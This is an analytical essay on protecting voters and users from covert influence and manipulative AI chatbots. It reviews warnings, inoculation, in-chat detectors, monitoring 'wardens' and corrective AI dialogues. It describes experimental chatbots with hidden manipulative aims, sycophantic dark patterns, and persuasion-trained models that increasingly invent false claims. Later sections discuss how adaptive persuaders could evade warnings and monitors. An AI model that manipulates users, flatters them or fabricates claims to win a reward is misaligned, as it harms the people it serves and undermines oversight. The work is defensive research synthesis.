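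### The free-expression objection

Rubio's complaint is a version of the main objection to all such bodies, which is that a government with the power to protect people's beliefs can use it to control them. Suppose a government proposes the tax, and an agency that answers to it then announces that a foreign power is spreading arguments against it. Whether or not the announcement was true, it would discredit every citizen who had made the same arguments honestly, and the government would benefit.

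Some governments already decide which statements are false. In Singapore, a 2019 law lets any minister order a correction to a statement that the minister considers false and against the public interest. The author must comply before contesting the order, and can go to court only after asking the same minister to reconsider. This lets Singapore respond to false rumours very quickly, but it also lets ministers judge claims about their own policies.

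In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election. Intelligence documents suggested that Russia had helped the little-known winner, Călin Georgescu, through artificial accounts on TikTok and other platforms. Nobody had measured how many votes the campaign changed, and the experiments on covert influence give little reason to assume that it won him most of his votes. The court also cancelled the votes of everyone who had chosen a candidate for their own reasons. GCSP cites the case as an example of how hard it is to respond to such campaigns without undermining democracy.

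Many governments that defend against hidden influence are also preparing to use it. Yin and Heng describe a Pentagon programme that would use commercial AI to detect an adversary's messages, reply with text, audio and video, and measure in real time how well the replies work. China's armed forces treat "cognitive domain operations" as a strategic priority, NATO has a team whose goal is "cognitive superiority", and Australia plans to train specialists in cognitive warfare. No technical barrier would stop a government from using such a system on its own citizens. Officials who counter influence campaigns may also be slow to expose a technique that their own government relies on.

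Supporters of public defences reply that agencies can act on behaviour instead of content. An investigator can show that one office abroad runs 200 supposedly local accounts without deciding whether the accounts are right about the tax. This is the strongest reply because it matches the covertness criterion and protects people who openly hold the same view. It is still incomplete, because volunteers for a cause also post the same message at the same time, and the Telegram tests suggest that detectors would flag some political communities far more often than others. VIGINUM's criteria also include misleading content as well as artificial spread.

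Independence from ministers would help in the tax example. An ethics and scientific committee oversees VIGINUM's work, but the agency remains inside the prime minister's administration. A body that answered to parliament, with members the government couldn't dismiss, would be more credible when it accused or cleared the government's opponents.

Publishing the evidence lets outsiders test an accusation, especially when platforms share data such as the app records that X has withdrawn. But Catena and colleagues warn that overreacting to Russian provocations can deepen public anxiety, and an alarming report about posts that almost nobody read could do the same.

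People also need a way to appeal, because a detector can flag many genuine accounts. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons when they restrict a post or account, to consider complaints and to take part in disputes before independent bodies. An appeal may come too late for someone who loses an account a week before a vote, so a platform that isn't sure an account is fake should choose a milder step, such as not recommending its posts until a person has reviewed it.

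Al-Rodhan (2026), in *The Future of Cognitive Security as the new SIXTH Domain Battleground*, accepts much of the objection, writing that "overly protective measures can themselves become sources of insecurity". But closing public agencies leaves investigation mostly to AI developers and platforms, which have commercial interests and can't use secret intelligence to trace an operation to a foreign government. A public body with a narrow remit, which exposes covert foreign operations, publishes its evidence and has no power to remove speech, seems safer than a ministry that judges truth or no public investigator. It should also have no part in its government's influence operations abroad.

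## Defences in people: warnings, training and assistants

No public agency can see a voter's private conversation with a chatbot, and the chatbot's developer may be responsible for any slant in its replies. The voter then depends on what she knows and on any tools she has chosen. Psychologists have tried to help people in this position by warning them before a conversation, teaching them to recognise manipulative techniques, marking suspect replies as they appear, and letting them talk with an AI that corrects false beliefs.

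### A notice before the conversation

A warning works by changing how people interpret a message. People who take a reply for neutral advice consider only whether its facts are true and relevant, while people who expect persuasion also consider why the speaker chose those facts. The voter who read five true facts about the tax mistook them for a fair sample, and a warning about selective evidence directly targets that mistake.

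Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested such a notice on 3,208 Americans. Some participants read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. These participants then talked with a model instructed to change their view, while a control group had the same conversation without the notice. In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political topics with Grok 4.5.

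The notice reduced the shift in people's views by 1.81 points out of 100 in the first experiment and 3.23 in the second, though the margin of error for the second result just included zero. Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the model would argue for. Their shift fell by 3.50 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from the general notice's effect. This helps defenders, who often won't know which way a chatbot is slanted.

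Orchinik and Rand's main result is that warnings reduced persuasion by 48.1 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 36.8 to 59.5). In the same experiments, however, people without a warning shifted by 8.42 points on average, and warnings reduced that shift by an average of 2.06 points, which suggests a reduction of about a quarter.

The figures differ because of how the researchers pooled the topics. They got 48.1 per cent by calculating a percentage reduction for each topic or style of argument and averaging those, and 2.06 by averaging the reductions in points. Such averages give more weight to precise results, and the housing experiment was much more precise than the other. Judging by the margins of error, its result in points would count about nine times as much as the general notice's result in the second experiment. The average shift of 8.42 points probably weights the two experiments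 more evenly, because the shifts varied so much. It is also very uncertain, with an interval from 0.50 to 16.34.

Dividing a weighted average reduction by a plain average of the original shifts can understate the percentage reduction. Suppose a notice halves the shift on two topics, from 4 points to 2 on housing and from 14 to 7 on the other. If housing counts nine times as much, the average reduction is 2.5 points, which is only 28 per cent of 9, the plain average of the original shifts. In the real data, the percentage reductions varied no more between topics than chance would produce, so "about half" is a fair description of the reduction on a typical topic. A planner who needs to know how many points a notice would take off the shift should use 2.06, with a range of 0.73 to 3.40.

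Persuasion did not account for all of the 8.42 points. The models argued against people's starting views unless those views were near the middle, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, even without hearing an argument. If, for example, 3 of 8 points came from this drift, only 5 would be persuasion, and a 2-point reduction would remove 40 per cent of it rather than 25 per cent.

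General trust in AI fell 0.83 points more on a 100-point scale among people who saw a warning than among those who didn't. This difference was too small to distinguish from zero, so the warning doesn't seem to have made people lose trust in AI generally. But every model in these experiments argued for one side, so nobody knows how people who had read the warning would treat a balanced answer. Participants also read it moments before a single conversation, whereas users of a real product might see it hundreds of times. Orchinik and Rand add that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs than for political questions with good arguments on both sides.

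A shorter disclosure may not be enough. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a shopping experiment in which fewer than one in four people noticed that a chatbot was steering them towards sponsored products. Labelling the products "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce the effect. The tax voter might likewise need to know how a sponsor can select facts, as well as who the sponsor is.

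### Inoculation, from McGuire to YouTube

The psychologist William McGuire proposed in 1961 that people could build resistance to persuasion much as they build resistance to disease after a vaccine. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) describes the two parts of the method. People first learn that someone may attack a belief they hold, which motivates them to defend it. They then meet a weakened version of the attack along with a reply to it, so they have counterarguments ready. McGuire found that this protected a belief better than giving people more reasons to hold it.

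In the tax example, a teacher might warn the voter a week before the vote that a group with a stake in the result could give her only the favourable facts. The teacher would show her a short, obviously one-sided list about some other tax and ask her what was missing. If the lesson worked, she would ask the same question about the chatbot's reply.

McGuire's method protected particular beliefs, but nobody can predict every false story, so later psychologists taught people to recognise techniques that many such stories share. In *Bad News*, players spread misinformation on a simulated social network using six techniques, such as polarisation and conspiratorial reasoning. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, instead used 90-second videos about techniques such as emotional language, false dichotomies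 and scapegoating. The videos ran as YouTube advertisements and reached about 5.4 million users. Komissarov reports that viewers became better at recognising manipulative content, and that each view cost about five cents. A similar campaign in Germany had more than 42 million views.

Researchers still disagree about whether this training makes people more discerning or only more doubtful. The strongest evidence for better discernment is Simchon and colleagues' analysis of 33 experiments, which found improvement after both games and videos. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford points out that all the data came from the research group's own studies. If the false items in those studies had unrealistically clear signs of being false, people could learn to spot them without getting better at judging real news. More experiments of the same kind wouldn't fix this, so Stafford gives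 considerable weight to an independent study that found more scepticism but no better discernment.

Other estimates of the benefit are modest. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* pooled 12 comparisons and found that inoculation improved people's ability to tell credible from misleading content by 0.20 standard deviations. The effect on intention to share misinformation was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, apparently because of one unusual result. Without that result, the estimate was a clear reduction of 0.12 standard deviations. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, training people to judge accuracy helped them with only one of four kinds of statement, false claims that favoured delaying climate action, by 0.11 standard deviations.

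### Recognising manipulation and judging truth

People can learn to recognise manipulative techniques without getting better at recognising false statements. Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, which reports five studies with 7,286 people. Earlier researchers had mostly asked people to identify techniques in invented posts that made no true or false claim. Pennycook and colleagues used headlines based on real true and false news, and separately varied whether the wording was emotionally manipulative.

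A video about emotional manipulation helped people identify it but did not help them tell true headlines from false ones. One reason may be that emotional wording is a poor guide to truth. If half the true headlines and half the false ones use it, spotting it every time would not help a person decide which headlines to believe. According to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the researchers themselves suggest that people tend to overlook accuracy when they read social media.

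An accuracy prompt addresses that oversight by reminding people to consider whether what they read is true. When the researchers combined one with the video, people became better at telling true headlines from false ones because they believed more of the true ones. This is the opposite of the general doubt that critics of inoculation fear. A training course should therefore ask people to judge whether claims are true as well as to name techniques. The tax voter would still be exposed, since she would correctly judge all five facts to be true.

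Training can also influence what people choose to read. Chun, Durbin and colleagues (2024), in *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, tested inoculation against messages from dubious experts. According to the paper's full title, the training discourages people from reading unreliable sources but "fails to neutralize misinformation". That may be enough protection against a website that has to attract readers, but it would help less when a chatbot repeats the site's claims without naming the site.

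### Forgetting and boosters

Training given months before an election may be of little use by the time people vote. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, followed people for about a month in five experiments with 11,759 participants. The table shows the effects in standard deviations, compared with control groups.

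| Training | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster at 8 or 9 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about scientists' agreement on climate change | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| *Bad News* game | 0.78 | 0.24, not statistically detectable | Not detectable | Not detectable |
| Video about emotional language | 0.30 | Not measured in this experiment | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

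The rows show how each effect faded, but they are a poor basis for comparing formats because the tests differed. In the test of the text, people read a misleading petition and estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Estimates fell by 4.8 percentage points among people without the training and rose by 7.3 points among those who had read the text beforehand. After the game, people rated the reliability of misleading posts, so greater distrust of everything would also count as success. The video test was less prone to this problem because people had to tell manipulative posts from neutral ones.

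How long the video's effect lasts is also less certain than the table suggests. The effect was still detectable after 29 days in the experiment shown, but Maertens and colleagues write in their general discussion that the effects of both the video and the game stop being detectable within two weeks.

People who remembered more of the training resisted better, and memory mattered more than how motivated they felt. After 29 days, the effect was 0.23 without a booster video, 0.25 when the original video was repeated, and 0.26 after a video reminding people of the threat from misinformation. A third booster, which went over how to recognise emotional language again, left an effect of 0.44. Alarming people about manipulation therefore seems to do little unless they also get something to remember. For the text and probably for other formats, most of the forgetting happened early, so an election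 authority would do better to run a short reminder in the last few days before a vote than a longer course months earlier.

### Warnings during a chat

A tool that monitors the conversation avoids the problem of forgetting, because it warns people when they need it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built one called AI Watchdog. A separate language model checks each exchange for five "dark patterns", meaning tactics that steer people against their own interests. These are flattery, favouring a brand, pretending to have human experiences, slipping in topics the user didn't ask about, and encouraging harmful behaviour. When the model finds one, a cartoon dog beside the chat barks and shows a question for the user to consider.

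The researchers tested it on 150 Americans, 30 in each of five groups. Everyone planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used a dark pattern in 10 of its 28 replies. After each of those 10 replies, the user chose whether to follow the chatbot's suggestion.

| Group | Share of manipulative suggestions followed |
|---|---|
| No protection | 71.7% |
| Briefing on the five patterns beforehand | 60.0% |
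| Briefing, plus writing a manipulative message | 59.3% |
| Warning during the chat, easy to dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning during the chat, with a compulsory written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warning produced a statistically clear reduction. In one choice, the chatbot favoured a lower-rated, more expensive hotel, and 50 per cent of the unprotected group chose it, compared with 13 per cent of those who got dismissible warnings. Making people write a reply was meant to make them think, but it had no clear benefit. The groups were too small to show that it did harm.

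The warnings changed people's choices but didn't make them more aware of manipulation. All participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80 per cent never flagged a manipulative reply, and the warnings didn't increase flagging. People who scored well on the Misinformation Susceptibility Test flagged somewhat more, but they followed the chatbot's suggestions about as often as anyone else. Skill at judging false headlines is therefore a poor guide to whether someone will resist a slanted assistant.

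False alarms are the main obstacle to using such a detector every day. In the group with dismissible warnings, it missed about 1.3 of the 10 planted patterns and gave about 4 alerts during the 18 replies with no planted pattern. A few of those alerts may have been justified, but human coders found dark patterns in only 2 per cent of such replies. If one reply in a hundred were manipulative in ordinary use, the same error rates would produce about 26 false alarms for every correct one. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that people stop noticing repeated warnings, though varying a warning's appearance slows this down. Their sessions lasted 30 to 40 minutes, too short to show whether users would come to ignore the detector.

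*DISARM*, an interface from another group, had a much larger effect but didn't have to detect anything. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing people who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. After the third reply, half of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users could open the reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and its possible aim.

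People without the interface moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's aim, and people with it moved 3.3 points, a reduction of 78 per cent. But the researchers had instructed the chatbot to choose a tactic before writing each reply, and the interface displayed that choice as a tag. A dishonest developer would not supply this information. When the researchers tried to detect tactics from the text alone, two members of their team agreed only moderately about which tactics were present. An AI classifier's agreement with them was hardly better than chance, at most 0.106 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

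The 78 per cent figure therefore estimates what nearly perfect detection might achieve, and it combines the effects of the notice, tags and explanations. Orchinik and Rand's plain notice had a substantial effect by itself, so an experiment comparing the full interface with a notice alone would show how much the tags and explanations add. The study that produced the 78 per cent figure also didn't include an honest chatbot, so it didn't measure how often people would reject good advice after a false tag.

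Users who saw the tags rarely confronted the chatbot. In about 40 per cent of their messages they carried on without resistance, and they disputed its claims about six times as often as they challenged its motives. Those who carried on more often tended to shift further, though they may have been easier to persuade from the start. The researchers worry about a "protective honeypot", an interface so reassuring that people stay in a conversation they should leave. A button that ends the chat and calls the bank may be more useful to someone talking with a fraudster than a better explanation of the fraud.

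### Learning how a language model works

Training in AI literacy teaches people about the source of a message. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), participants played the part of a language model for about 15 minutes. They predicted the next word, imitated sample answers and then chose the replies that a scoring system would reward. Some exercises covered persuasion, including how models use emotional appeals and tailor them to a person. A control group watched a video on the history of AI.

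The 274 participants then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money for no particular reason, and one recommended hotels. The odds of being persuaded were 42 per cent lower after the role-play. Odds are the number of people persuaded divided by the number not persuaded, so they fall by a larger percentage than the share of people persuaded. In the control group, 32.4 per cent agreed to give money to the second chatbot. If the average reduction applied there, about 22 per cent would have agreed after the role-play. The result only narrowly passed the usual statistical test, and participants knew no real money was at stake.

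The training also made people less likely to agree to the charity's request. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible limitation, because a defence that works equally against fraudsters and charities hasn't taught people to tell them apart. They did find a hint that trained people could tell the difference. Among those who agreed to pay, trained people offered the charity more than untrained people did and offered the other chatbot less. But this compares only the people whom each chatbot had persuaded, and the trained and untrained people among them may have differed in other ways.

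It is also unclear why the training worked. People who had done the role-play rated their own AI literacy higher, but those with higher ratings were no harder to persuade, and trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups. A school that judged such a course by a literacy questionnaire could therefore be wrong about whether it had made students harder to persuade.

Even a very short lesson can help with some tasks. *Cognitive Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence* describes a three-minute lesson in thinking before responding and checking important information. People who took it scored 65.3 per cent on decisions about AI-related security, compared with 57.4 per cent for the control group, a gain of 7.9 percentage points (reported as 7.9 per cent).

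Komissarov argues that people can't learn such caution from instruction alone and need to experience AI failures, for instance by receiving invented citations or undeserved praise. This is plausible, particularly for flattery, because people are unlikely to guard against something they enjoy and don't recognise. Komissarov cites an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, in which users gave higher ratings to exchanges that were more likely to distort their beliefs, judgements or actions. But the evidence that experiencing failures helps is so far Komissarov's informal observation of students. Orchinik and Rand found that a few sentences of instruction reduced persuasion without any such experience, which counts against the strongest version of the argument. In the AI Watchdog experiment, having participants write a manipulative message added almost nothing to the effect of a briefing,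 though the groups were small.

### AI conversations that correct false beliefs

A chatbot can also weaken people's false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested this in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds, while a control group discussed an unrelated subject with the model. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average and was still lower two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

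The conversations probably worked because the model could answer each person's own reasons. Someone writing an article about the moon landings has to guess which argument readers find convincing. In a conversation, the person can say which argument convinces them, and the chatbot can explain why the flag appeared to wave or why no stars are visible in the photographs. The same ability to produce relevant facts quickly gives AI its advantage in political persuasion.

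Conversations with an AI can therefore also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue either for or against a theory that people were unsure about. It was about as good at strengthening the belief as at weakening it. A later corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs, which is encouraging but only helps people who have such a conversation. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy theories.

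That last result gives honest correction an advantage on questions of fact, because someone defending a false theory soon runs out of true evidence. Honest correction has no such advantage on the tax, where a model can find accurate facts for either side. A conversation that "corrected" the voter's opinion would be another attempt to persuade her. An assistant would serve her better by listing the strongest considerations on both sides and leaving the decision to her.

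Corrective conversations also depend on people choosing to have them. The researchers paid believers to take part, but someone convinced of a conspiracy may see no reason to discuss it with a chatbot, or may choose one that agrees. Warnings could make correction harder. Orchinik and Rand note that people who distrust AI are less persuaded by it, whether its influence is helpful or harmful. A campaign that taught everyone to distrust chatbots might therefore protect some people from manipulation but keep others from being talked out of a delusion. Nobody has yet tested whether a notice like theirs weakens an honest correction, and someone should do so before the notice goes on every chatbot.

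### Relying on an assistant

A person who asks an assistant to check every claim inherits its mistakes. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues tested a model that correctly identified about 90 per cent of false headlines, but its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when the model labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when it gave an uncertain verdict. Newer models make fewer such errors, but people may also check their answers less.

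Accuracy on headlines doesn't guarantee accuracy on the news in general. Stafford quotes a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in which 45 per cent of AI assistants' answers about the news had at least one significant problem. Sourcing was seriously wrong in 31 per cent of all answers, and a user can't judge a source that the assistant has misnamed or left out.

Asking a second assistant helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, and two assistants that search the web may find the same poisoned page. Google's and Microsoft's assistants both repeated the false accusation against James Talarico, so a voter who checked one against the other could have become more confident that it was true.

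A protective assistant also gives whoever controls it power over the user. AI Watchdog changed people's decisions without making them more aware of manipulation, and a dishonest company could use a similar tool to steer its users. Such a tool reads every conversation, so its owner could learn who is easiest to influence. Poonsiriwong and colleagues therefore recommend that the tool run on the user's device and that independent auditors examine it. Their prototype used a downloadable model partly for this reason, though the model still ran on the researchers' server.

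For decisions with serious consequences, the best check is often one that doesn't involve AI. At Arup, a phone call to the real finance chief would have exposed the fraud. A voter can read the official costing of a tax, and someone growing afraid of his neighbours can talk to a friend who knows them.

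## Testing a defence against an attacker who adapts

An attacker can read any warning that appears on a chatbot and work around it, but can't easily stop a voter from reading the official costing of a tax. Engineers who protect classifiers expect attackers to adapt, so they test their defences with adaptive attacks. Researchers who study how to protect people from persuasion rarely do this, so a defence that works in their tests may fail against a persuader who adapts to it.

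Suppose an election authority wants every chatbot to show a short notice about one-sided evidence in the month before a vote on the tax. It has money for one large experiment to test whether the notice works.

### A procedure for judging a defence

The authority should first decide which influence it wants the notice to stop. *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions* (2023) points out that an intervention may work on one kind of misinformation but not another. One kind is "paltering", which misleads people without being literally false. The five true facts about the tax are an example, so the authority would learn very little from a test with invented headlines.

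A warning that works against argument may fail against flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk about a real personal conflict to a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot slightly less than people who saw no banner, but the banner did not reliably make them less convinced that they were in the right or more willing to make amends. One possible reason is that it didn't make them feel any less understood.

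Next, the authority has to choose which outcome to measure. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, argue that most studies of misinformation should measure discernment, using both true and false items. A test with only false items counts any fall in belief as a success. Some disinformation campaigns may aim to make people distrust everything, and one that succeeded would look like an effective defence on such a test.

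Guay and his co-authors recommend measuring the effect on discernment first, then looking at true and false items separately. Suppose one notice raises belief in true items by 6 points and in false items by 2, while another lowers belief in true items by 2 and in false items by 6. Both improve discernment by 4 points, but the first makes people more trusting and the second more doubtful. This calculation gives equal weight to rejecting a truth and believing a falsehood. Researchers who disagree, perhaps because true news is much more common, should choose other weights and register them before the experiment.

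An opinion about a tax is neither true nor false, but the authority can adapt the idea. Some participants would talk with a slanted chatbot, and others with an honest one that corrects a common mistake about the tax's revenue. A good notice would weaken the slanted chatbot's influence much more than the honest one's.

The authority should also measure what people do. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), an AI that argued against conspiracy theories had about three times as much effect on what people were willing to post as an AI that argued for them. Arguing against the theories still had the larger effect on willingness to post even with models that were at least as good at strengthening the beliefs as at weakening them. A study of beliefs alone would have missed this difference.

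Researchers should then follow up with participants, because the notice has to work until the vote. Shortly before the 2024 election, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI-written material could counter election misinformation among 5,432 registered US voters. Their second survey, one to three weeks later, had 4,385 participants (81 per cent as many), so a follow-up of this length is practical. If the defence is an assistant, the follow-up should include a test without it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports that talking with an AI reduced people's belief in misinformation but didn't leave them with lasting skill at judging it for themselves.

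### The cost to honest persuasion

Two experiments suggest that the wording of a warning affects how much it weakens honest correction. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) first told some believers in conspiracy theories that an AI would try to change their minds. The AI's arguments still reduced their belief about as much as when it seemed neutral. But only 132 people received this warning, and the researchers had planned the sample to detect a halving of the effect, so they could easily have missed a smaller loss.

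*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found such a loss in a study of 2,144 Americans. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to correct economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read a warning that its training data favoured the political party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 40). Without a warning, 34.4 per cent of people completely abandoned the misconception, compared with 22.1 per cent of those who read the strongest warning. Warned participants wrote and argued more, and their general trust in AI fell slightly.

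Telling people that a chatbot wants to persuade them may therefore do less damage than telling them it opposes their side. Someone who wanted to protect a false belief could use the second warning to attack an honest chatbot. Neither experiment used Orchinik and Rand's notice about selective evidence, so the authority would still have to test its own wording.

Whether a defence does more good than harm also depends on how common manipulation is. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a "warden", a second AI that reads a conversation and privately advises the user. In their study of 120 people, participants made the decision a chatbot was secretly promoting 65.4 per cent of the time without a warden and 30.4 per cent with one. But when the chatbot was honest, the warden reduced the share of people who made the right decision by 8.6 percentage points. In a hiring task,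 for instance, it often mistook a fair discussion of two candidates for steering.

If 50 of every 1,000 conversations were manipulative, these rates would mean the warden prevented about 18 bad decisions and caused about 82. If all mistakes were equally serious, at least one conversation in five would have to be manipulative for the warden to do more good than harm. If a successful manipulation did ten times as much damage as a false alarm, the threshold would fall to about one in 40. These are rough figures from a small study, but they show why a warden might suit conversations about investments better than everyday chat.

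### Persuaders who knew about the defence

Researchers have published very little on whether AI persuaders can adapt to defeat defences meant to protect people. None of the 2025 and 2026 trials described here measured the effect on people of an AI persuader that had been told about such a defence or trained against one. The published instructions for Wachowiak's manipulative chatbot don't mention the warden. Poonsiriwong and colleagues fixed in advance which replies would be manipulative. The chatbot in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* had instructions to back off when a user resisted, which a real fraudster probably wouldn't do.

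These chatbots could still change their arguments in response to what users wrote, for example if someone who had seen a warning asked for evidence. But they had no chance to learn from hundreds of earlier failures, as a determined attacker would.

The closest published experiment used an AI as the target. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors in cases based on historical London trials. Another model played the juror and reported how likely it was to convict. One version of the juror, described as "stubborn", began at 10 per cent. Before training, one prosecutor raised this juror's figure by an average of 49 percentage points. After 100 rounds of training that rewarded it for changing the juror's mind, it raised the figure by 86 points, almost the maximum possible. The number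 of invented claims also grew from about one per case to more than six.

Training against a resistant target can thus produce a persuader that overcomes the resistance, at least when the target is an AI. The result is weaker evidence about people, and a low starting belief isn't the same as a warning or a training course. Resistance may also push an attacker towards more lying. The prosecutor used false information in nearly all cases after training against the stubborn juror, compared with 73 per cent after training against the neutral one.

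The election authority could run a modest version of this test on people. It would give the persuader the exact text of the notice and ask for 20 ways around it. A chatbot might, for example, mention the warning, offer one weak argument against the tax to seem balanced, and then give its five favourable facts. Researchers would try each approach on a small group and test the most effective one again on new people. They should choose a subject where changing someone's mind does little harm, and monitor the conversations, as Velez and colleagues did with a system that alerted their team at once to unsafe exchanges.

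### An illustrative calculation

This example combines figures from different experiments to show what adaptation could do. In Orchinik and Rand's trials, people without a warning shifted by an average of 8.42 points. A warning that removes 48.1 per cent of that shift leaves 4.37 points. If the attacker then trains its model to be 51 per cent more persuasive, the largest gain from post-training in the 2025 UK experiments, the shift among warned people rises to about 6.6 points. This undoes 55 per cent of the warning's original protection.

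But this attacker has become more persuasive to everyone, and the warning still removes 48.1 per cent of its influence. An attacker that halved the warning's effect without becoming more persuasive to people who hadn't seen it would get almost the same result among warned people.

| Attacker | Shift without a warning | Shift with a warning | Share removed by the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.42 | 4.37 | 48.1% |
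| More persuasive in general | 12.71 | 6.60 | 48.1% |
| Adapted to the warning | 8.42 | 6.40 | 24.0% |

If the authority tested only people who had been warned, it could hardly tell the last two attackers apart. The difference matters because it should keep the notice in one case and rewrite it in the other. It therefore needs four groups, so that it can test both the original and the improved persuader on people with and without the notice.

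A warning's reach matters as much as the attacker's adaptation. If only 30 per cent of the people who talk to the chatbot see the warning, the average reduction falls to about 14 per cent, and the original attacker still shifts the whole group by 7.2 points on average. The reduction may be smaller still if the people who skip the warning are the ones who need it most.

Multiplying these figures assumes that each effect stays the same when the others change, which nobody has tested. The 8.42 points come from Americans and include some drift unrelated to persuasion, while the 51 per cent comes from one model tested on people in the UK. A model trained to persuade might rely on piling up facts, and a warning about selective evidence might work especially well against that. The model might instead learn a technique the warning doesn't mention. The result also depends on the method of averaging.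 If the warning removes a fixed 2.06 points (Orchinik and Rand's other estimate) and the remaining shift grows by 51 per cent, warned people shift by 9.6 points, more than the original 8.42 points for unwarned people.

### Combining defences

A second defence can catch some of what the first misses. Suppose a developer's filter stops 60 per cent of manipulative replies, and a monitor on the user's own device, working alone, would also catch 60 per cent. Of every 1,000 manipulative replies, 160 get past both if their failures are unrelated, but 400 do if both miss the same replies, as many as with the filter alone.

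Real defences will probably fall between these extremes. The replies that pass the filter tend to be subtle, so the monitor is also likely to miss them, particularly if both tools are language models that rely on the same cues. An attacker who adapts can increase the overlap in what the tools miss by testing replies against both and sending only those that pass. Two tools whose errors are unrelated on ordinary manipulation could then both fail on this attacker's messages.

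The combination of tools that protects people best may also interrupt them most, because unrelated errors produce more false warnings. If two tools each wrongly flag 5 per cent of honest replies, users see warnings on nearly 10 per cent of those replies when the mistakes are unrelated, but on only 5 per cent when they coincide.

A set of defences is better if they fail for different reasons. A bank's delay on a large payment still works after a fraudster has fooled both the customer and the customer's AI monitor. Fact-checking might complement a warning if resistance leads attackers to invent claims. This happened in Wei's simulated trials, where the claims invented later in training were also easier to recognise as false.

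Some defences also work better together than alone. Training people to spot emotional manipulation improved their judgement of headlines only when Pennycook and his colleagues added a reminder about accuracy. Researchers therefore have to test the combination as well as its parts. For example, one defence might leave 50 per cent of the original shift and another 60 per cent. Together they would leave 30 per cent if they worked independently. If they leave 45 per cent instead, they overlap, and the second may not be worth adding.

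### Signs of a misleading evaluation

A common mistake is to treat recognising manipulation as resisting it. In the AI Watchdog experiment, participants flagged 4 per cent of flattering replies and followed the suggestions in 77 per cent. When the chatbot pretended to have human experiences, they flagged 14 per cent of replies but still followed the suggestions in 73 per cent. *Beyond Belief* (2026) reports a similar gap in language models, which may act on information they have rated as untrustworthy. In one model, an unrelated message lowered the credibility of misinformation almost as much as examples meant to teach the model caution. This is a good reason to give the control group a notice about something unrelated.

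A study with one of the features below can still be useful, but a planner should not treat its headline figure as the protection a population would get.

| Sign | What may have happened instead | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The test includes only false items | People became more doubtful of everything | The design that Guay and colleagues criticise |
| Researchers measure outcomes within minutes | The protection fades before people need it | Orchinik and Rand's warning trials |
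| The attacker never changes | The defence works only until attackers learn about it | Poonsiriwong and colleagues' preset manipulative replies |
| The report counts recognition or lower trust as resistance | People noticed the influence and followed it anyway | The banners that Ibrahim and colleagues tested, had they measured only trust |
| Nobody measures harm to useful persuasion | People also rejected good advice | *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, which had no honest chatbot |
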